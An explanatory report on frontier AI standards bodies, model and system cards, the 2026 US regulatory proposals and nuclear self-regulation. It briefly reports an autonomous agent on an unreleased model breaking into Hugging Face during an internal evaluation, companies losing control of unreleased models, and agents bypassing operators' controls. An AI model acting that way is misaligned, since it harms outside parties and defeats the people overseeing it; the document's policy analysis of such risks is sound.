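# Industry standards bodies for frontier AI and the comparison of model cards

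## What a frontier AI standards body and a model card are

A standards body for frontier AI is an organisation that writes shared requirements for the most capable AI models and the companies that train them. It may also test the models, audit the companies or act against those that don't meet the requirements. A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model can do, which tests the developer ran, what risks it found and what safeguards it put in place. Developers don't share a common format for these cards, and creating one is among the first things a standards body could do. In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies proposed an industry-wide body, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning one.

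### Frontier models and the evidence about them

The definition of a frontier model changes as the field advances. One working definition comes from *Our mission*, the statement of purpose of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or on tests of dangerous abilities, every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model can qualify without being the best in the world, because the Forum deliberately made the definition broad to bring in more companies. Other proposals use training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training the model, which is simpler to check but a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

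Few companies can build frontier AI models, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. A developer can test a model before release, run it with the safeguards off, and watch how its own staff use it. Outsiders mostly have access only to the released model with the safeguards on.

Governments have examined frontier models more closely than the public has. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none. But little of this reaches the public. The Associated Press reported in November, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that the office had stopped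 publishing its research. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. So the public relies mainly on the developer's own account for some of the most important questions, such as what a model can do with its safeguards removed.

### From a two-page card to a 319-page one

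Model cards were originally meant to warn buyers about systems that worked well on average but badly for some people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. The record would break down test results by group (age, sex, skin type) and by combinations of groups. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The systems' documentation, where there was any, gave buyers little warning of this.

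The proposed card had nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

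Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards partly for comparison, and expected that users could compare models "in a well-informed way" if the format became standard. They also let developers tailor the headings to the model, describe the training data vaguely if necessary, and withhold proprietary training techniques. These concessions were sensible for a voluntary format that had to fit any trained model, but they are less suitable for a document that the public reads for evidence of catastrophic risk.

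The format spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded the models.

A general-purpose frontier model has no single intended use, and the most pressing questions about it did not arise for a narrow model such as a smile detector. They include whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, or break into a computer network without human help. Model cards grew to cover these questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI now call theirs system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, defines them broadly as technical reports on how a company develops, evaluates and deploys an AI system, including its capabilities, safety tests, limitations and safeguards.

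The word "system" in "system card" reflects the fact that people use a model together with the safeguards and tools around it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) issued one card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are two configurations of the same model. In Fable 5, the general-access version, separate programs called classifiers screen requests and answers. Test results for the model alone are therefore a poor guide to the public version of Fable 5, and vice versa. The card is 319 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

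Developers also revise cards after release, sometimes on important points, so anyone who quotes a card needs to note the version's date. On June 25, Anthropic corrected the summary of the Fable 5 card, which had listed the model's alignment risk (roughly, the risk that the model itself acts against its operators' intentions) as "low" when the body of the card listed it as "very low". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By the end of the month, OpenAI (2026) had added results from updated versions of some alignment tests and an appendix on Dots, a line of always-on agents that run on the model.

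People use "model card" and "system card" loosely. In the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry records a change from "model card" to "system card" on page 13, and an entry four days later contains the phrase "the Opus 4.5 model card". This report uses "model card", the older and plainer term, for both unless the difference matters.

### Cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

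Frontier developers publish two other kinds of document that are easy to confuse with the card.

A safety framework is a standing policy that commits a company in advance to having certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include classifiers, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security measures. OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the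 company's first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

The framework sets the threshold, and the developer reports in the model card whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations first among its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic put five new versions of that policy into effect between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A company may therefore measure its models against different thresholds in cards published a few months apart.

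A risk report covers the company's models together. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, whatever its release schedule, on all the models it has deployed publicly by a given date and some that it uses only internally. A model card is mostly test results, but a risk report must also judge how much risk remains after the safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the August 2026 report. That report included an unreleased model, called "Model 2", which model cards would miss if they appeared only at product releases. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5.

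Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows how the documents work together. Anthropic's framework at the time required it to document, for any model that crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research, the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how Anthropic had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like", so the company published a separate report on sabotage risk and linked to it from the model card. A risk report has since informed a model card as well. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, and referred readers to the August risk report, which had attributed the change to recent incidents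 in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Five jobs that go by one name

"Standards body" can refer to organisations that do quite different jobs. Electric kettles are a useful example because all of these jobs exist for kettles, and different organisations usually do them.

| Job | An electric kettle | A frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing standards | A committee agrees how hot the handle may get, and that the kettle must switch off when it boils dry | Experts agree which dangerous abilities every developer must test for and what a card must state |
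| Testing models | A laboratory boils a sample dry and takes measurements | A tester runs the agreed evaluations on the model |
| Auditing companies | An inspector visits the factory to see whether the kettles on the line match the sample | An auditor examines records and controls to see whether the developer did what it claimed |
| Certifying auditors | An accreditation body checks that laboratories and inspectors are competent and independent of the manufacturer | The same, for those who test models and audit developers |
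| Enforcing rules | An authority orders a dangerous kettle out of the shops | A body with the power to do so holds up a release, fines a developer or expels it |

Doing one of these jobs well does not make up for the lack of another. A good laboratory will pass a dangerous kettle if the standard doesn't cover steam burns. A good standard and an honest test are of little use if the factory later switches to a cheaper thermostat and no auditor finds out. One organisation can do several of these jobs. The US road safety agency, for example, sets national standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the data. In AI, several organisations do some of these jobs, but none does all of them.

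The **Frontier Model Forum** comes closest to writing standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Member fees fund it, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each company, and revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year. Its mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science, and to help companies and others share information. They do not include testing its members' models or penalising its members. In practice, the Forum publishes briefs and technical reports. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts, and those to keep private, which bears on what belongs in a model card. That same month, its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats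 and worrying capabilities. The Forum also manages a $12 million fund for safety research, which has paid for new tests.

**CAISI** mainly tests AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was renamed after an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks as leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, signing voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry develop voluntary standards. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, and those with Google, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In October it released a 600-question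 chemistry test with Scale AI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a Scale executive says the questions had to be new to the models because models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores less meaningful. CAISI has also helped write guidance, including ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head.

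**ISO and IEC**, the international standards organisations, write standards, and other bodies certify compliance with them. Companies including OpenAI take part in their joint AI committee, SC 42. **MLCommons**, a consortium of companies and universities, builds shared benchmarks and publishes scores on them, so its work falls under testing.

The **Appia Foundation** is the newest. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source software projects, launched it on June 17, 2026, with 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among them. Appia turns general standards, such as those of ISO and IEC, into criteria that an assessor can check one by one. The criteria come in modules, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model can reuse the model developer's evidence. Appia writes the criteria, and third-party auditors would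 do the checking, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

None of these organisations certifies the auditors of frontier developers, and none can make a developer do anything. Anthropic writes in its Responsible Scaling Policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for the kind of outside review it wants for its risk reports. The policy also suggests that, in the shorter run, standards organisations and auditors might review developers' safety arguments and hold them to high standards by voluntary means.

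### What a reader of two cards cannot tell

Suppose two developers each publish a score on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and the first developer's model scores lower. That model may be less dangerous, or the first developer may have used a harder test, run the model with its safeguards on, or made less effort to draw out what the model could do. This effort, called elicitation, can fall short unintentionally. In an October 2024 review of its framework's first year, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, but a reader with only the scores could not have judged that.

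OpenAI has listed what an outside assessment of a frontier model should disclose: the system under test, the tools it had, how the testers elicited its abilities, what resources they gave it, and how they checked the results. Each item is a choice that can change a score. In a model card, the developer makes all of these choices and also decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The Simula centre compared the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and described this as an assessment of the documentation, not of the models. Current cards let outsiders assess little beyond the documentation. A fuller and more candid card may come from a company with a safer model or from one that only presents its model better.

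## The proposals of 2026 and the powers each would give

Most of the 2026 proposals would have someone outside the company examine a frontier model before release. If the examination went badly, some would still let the developer release the model, while others would let a standards body, a judge or the Commerce Secretary stop it. The power to stop a release also affects model cards, because a developer that needs permission has to produce whatever evidence the body asks for.

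### A 30-day review, voluntary at first

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* describes as a voluntary vetting regime. The order directed agencies to write a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It does not authorise mandatory licences, preclearance or permits for new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even so, the government forced Anthropic in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

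In July, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent institution for reviewing models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asks the US to set up a standards body based on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, which would have to be substantial to pay for first-rate researchers and enough computing power to test models at scale.

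The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold, and any model scoring above it would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over these models for assessment up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before being deployed in the US. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to models below the frontier. If the situation were serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

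The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs on tests relevant to national security. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and some would look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Hassabis suggests updating them about every quarter at first and retiring any that become too easy. Developers would help write the first tests, but the body would later write its own held-out tests, which developers would never see and so couldn't train their models to pass.

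Most of the body's power would come from the second, compulsory stage, which Hassabis describes only briefly. He doesn't explain who would decide whether the assessment works, or what a model would have to do to pass. A private body can't keep a model off the US market by itself, so Congress or a federal agency would have to give it that authority.

Hassabis says even less about documentation. Frontier developers would "be encouraged to adopt best practices, such as publishing model cards with technical details", along with good cybersecurity, vetting of key staff and enough resources for safety research. He does not define the technical details, propose a common format, or suggest that the body compare or check the cards. The body would be well placed to do so, since it would have its own test results for the models the cards describe.

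Hassabis's 30-day review before release would also not cover models that a company runs only internally, such as the one involved in one of the year's most serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agent was running on an unreleased model in an internal OpenAI evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

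### Required tests and a government veto

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had asked for more in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have required useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities showed that frontier models are a real risk to cybersecurity.

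Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the US. Every model above a threshold of training compute would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release. He would limit that power to the four areas and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

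Amodei's and Hassabis's proposals could lead to similar testers, but Amodei would make the tests compulsory from the start and leave the final decision to the government. His list of new requirements does not cover model cards. He regards disclosure as the previous stage of regulation, although the quality of the evidence in a card depends on the rules about what goes into it.

On September 12 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-part plan for slowing the industry down. Anthropic committed on its own to the first part, giving third-party evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the announcement and a reply from Hassabis, who called the direction correct and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon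 Musk of xAI also agreed with Amodei. An evaluator with an employee's access can see what a company does with a model months before release, which partly closes the gap in Hassabis's plan.

On November 30, Amodei turned this into an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and evaluators would work inside the companies. No one could use a powerful new model to develop its successors until a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days had passed. Amodei added that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

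Anthropic's lobbyists had meanwhile been showing Congress a narrower draft bill. According to CNA, which cites Politico, it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and large enough to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed so far has done harm on that scale. Commerce would therefore have to base its case on a forecast. The draft goes further on documentation than Amodei's essays, since it would require public reports on new models.

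Reactions to the draft depended on whether the reader feared the companies or the administration more. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. He also objected that the draft would override important state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, found the draft reasonable but weaker than a House bill from July, mainly in the powers it gave for rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock allowed that even someone who takes safety seriously might weaken those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. Anthropic had reason to distrust the administration, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February and suspended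 its models in June.

OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would require a CAISI evaluation before a model's release. But CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. On its small budget, CAISI might often fall behind. The institute also questions the blueprint's plan to create a market of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, and a government team might assess them faster and more independently.

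The American AI Security Act, which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in November, has a milder form of the same weakness. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the agency did not finish in time, the developer could release the model.

### The plan for an industry-run authority

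Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted a standards body with government backing, and the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. According to Li Jia (2026), of the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the draft stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

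Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, tentatively named SAFA. Nearly everything known about it comes from people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, for a September 24 story. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her outlet could not verify that story. An OpenAI spokesperson had supported part of it about ten days earlier, telling CNBC that the three companies were discussing a coordinated safety framework. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to the September reports, a working group was still considering candidates for chief executive, some of whom had not yet been approached.

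According to Li, SAFA would support third-party testing before release and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would spell out what companies must do to keep the safety promises they have already made. It would also certify external auditors, which none of the existing organisations does for frontier AI. The reported tasks do not include a common format for model cards, though one would fit well with the rules on incident reports.

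The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to add to its work, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the testing. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models it covers. The first round of assessments was not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers, who would be included later if their models crossed the threshold. Li reports that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry, since the companies setting the threshold compete with those it would cover.

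The reports do not describe any powers of enforcement, and the comparison with FINRA fails on this point. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, but nothing would oblige an AI developer to join SAFA or stay in it. The Frontier Model Forum already brings the same three companies together to work on standards. A person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. SAFA would add to the Forum's work if it tested models or certified auditors, but would add very little if it only published standards.

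### Four layers inside each company

On September 29, five days after the SAFA story, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, though the signatories call it "morally binding". It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes them at length.

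The Hugging Face break-in illustrates what each layer is supposed to do. In the first layer, the company monitors its models during training and deployment and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. Those controls should have caught an agent attacking an outside platform. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed. It might have found in advance that nobody was watching the evaluation closely enough. In the third layer, an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

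Each of the four layers operates inside a single company or under contract to it. The accord creates no common auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes. Two companies could therefore both comply in almost entirely different ways. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which may reduce the differences. None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. An unfavorable audit goes to the board committee, and the public learns of it only if the company chooses to disclose it in a model card or elsewhere.

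The administration has since added deadlines. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that its task force on AI gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Reuters reported in December that the companies must also set up their internal safety teams by then, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Developers may therefore hire auditors a month before there are agreed minimum standards to audit against.

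### Three bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues find that all three share a basic design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would run the evaluations and how severe the danger must be before the government can act.

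The **FRONTIER Act** is the oldest. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer's duties grow with its size:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.
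- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over the same period, must also retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO.

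The yearly auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, while the IVO judges whether those promises were good enough, based on whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is loose, since a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use it to justify a great deal of risk.

An IVO needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To get one, it must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. It can lose the licence if the models it verified later fall short. It has a defence if its report identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a strong reason to include its doubts in the report.

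If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary may then issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model for up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful defiance is a crime. The orders can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

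FRONTIER would also do the most on model cards. The transparency report must cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments, so it is effectively a model card. Developers may redact it to protect trade secrets and security, among other things. The bill would let the Under Secretary prescribe the "approaches, formats, and procedures" for these reports, which would be enough to create a common reporting standard for every frontier developer in the US. But the bill would not require the Under Secretary to use this power.

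Under the July text, the Under Secretary can raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reports for frontier developers. Trahan's revised outline of November 19 drops that restriction and keeps state laws that are more protective. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards for models.

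The **SAFE AI Act** goes furthest. Two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of it on November 19, according to Rep. Jacobs's office, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as a break-in at another company.

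SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a given level of human oversight in developing new models. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They think the bill's biggest problem is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, and in 2026 frontier models changed a good deal in much less time.

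Senator Adam Schiff introduced the **MONITOR Act** on December 3. It would create a licensing system that requires approval before any advanced model is released. Like FRONTIER, it would rely on independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the main change would be that developers could read the rules in advance and hold the government to them.

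The choice between private verifiers and government evaluators partly depends on who can recruit experts, which the government has struggled to do. But Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter most for biological and nuclear tests, because a good evaluator needs to know things that developers should not be able to read in a test report.

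A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with models already in use and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them slowed or shut down after an incident. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast reported that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

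None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has resisted anything he thinks could hold the industry back.

### The argument over self-policing

Critics say voluntary schemes are weakest when a company has something to hide. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that the companies had not been fully open about how they lost control of unreleased models. The groups want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They accept that the voluntary commitments are progress, but say the companies decide how far those commitments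 go.

Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also wants compulsory audits, adds a technical reason. She told AP, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. Senator Elizabeth Warren made the point about trust more personally, saying after a December 3 hearing on Nvidia chips that may have reached China that Huang's conduct showed why Congress has to pass laws. But that case concerns one chip maker's exports, so it is weak evidence about whether a standards body would work.

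The best argument for voluntary schemes is that they can start now. The companies can hire auditors this month, while most of SAFE would not apply until a year and a half after it passed. Hassabis would make the assessment compulsory only once it has been shown to work, which is sensible because a bad test written into law could be hard to remove. These arguments justify starting with a voluntary scheme, but not keeping it voluntary. Hassabis's plan would be more convincing if it set a date or a measurable condition for making the assessment compulsory, because the companies under review will always be able to argue that the tests need more work.

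Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar object to the whole approach. In September they announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence", which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or that is capable enough to dominate humans. Casar responded to Amodei's November outline by saying that slowing down is not enough. Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two sides disagree mostly about whether the technology can be built safely. A standards body could not settle that question, though its tests might change what people believe. Such a body would still be needed under a ban, because someone would have to measure whether a model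 met the bill's definition of superintelligence.

Zuckerberg makes the opposite objection. He rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, without any public or private body in charge. He could therefore oppose a joint regulator and still call the accord "a significant positive step", since the accord leaves each company to run its own controls. His approach works fairly well for harms to a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere. It gives much less protection to a bystander such as Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its evaluation.

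Trump suspects that something must be wrong when industry leaders ask for regulation. In a post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when business leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. They may be asking because the rules would hurt their competitors more, and the concern about SAFA's threshold is a version of this argument. Or each company may want to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. A company can have both motives, so a proposal is better judged by its details than by the sincerity of the person making it.

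### Who could stop a release

The table lists the proposals by the power that each would create.

| Proposal | Required? | Who tests or assesses | Who could stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | No | Federal agencies | Nobody, under the order itself |
| White House accord (September) | No | The company and an auditor it hires | The company |
| SAFA (planned) | No | Undecided | Nobody, as far as the reports go |
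| Hassabis's standards body (July) | Later | The body, with federal agencies and National Labs | The body, once passing its tests is compulsory |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Yes | CAISI and private assessors | Nobody; CAISI can only delay it until a deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Yes | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, for imminent large-scale harm |
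| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Licensed IVOs, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, for a limited time, if catastrophe is imminent |
| Amodei's June proposal | Yes | A government agency or authorised private organisations | The government, for unacceptable risk in four areas |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval |

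## What nuclear power, chemicals, offshore drilling and aviation learned from policing themselves

Most of the voluntary schemes of 2026 leave the final decision about a model with the company that made it. Other dangerous industries have tried similar arrangements, and some have lasted long enough for researchers to measure the results. American nuclear operators founded a body in 1979 that most assessments credit with making reactors safer. Chemical companies started a programme ten years later, but its members polluted more than comparable companies outside it. Both industries had just had a disaster that turned the public against all their companies, so that kind of pressure is not enough to make self-regulation work.

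### Nuclear power: private grades, with a regulator behind them

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, in addition to strict government rules. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of their chief executives. When the founders explained INPO to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, one of them conceded that the industry had equated safety with following the rules, according to an NRC transcript.

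The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of its final report, describes how INPO's reviews worked at the time. Every two years, a team of about 20 people reviewed each nuclear site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for that one review. The review took five or six weeks, two of them on site. The team looked at maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators handle exercises in a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

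INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO kept the grades from the public, but once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Other companies sometimes offered to lend staff to a struggling plant. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared being named to winning an Academy Award.

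Bad grades also cost money. The utilities insure their plants through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could read the grades at INPO's office and charged lower premiums to the best sites. No utility had ever left INPO, and one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably have lost its cover.

INPO also notified the regulator, the NRC, if it found serious problems at a particular plant, and the two met four times a year. The NRC ran its own inspections throughout and could close a plant.

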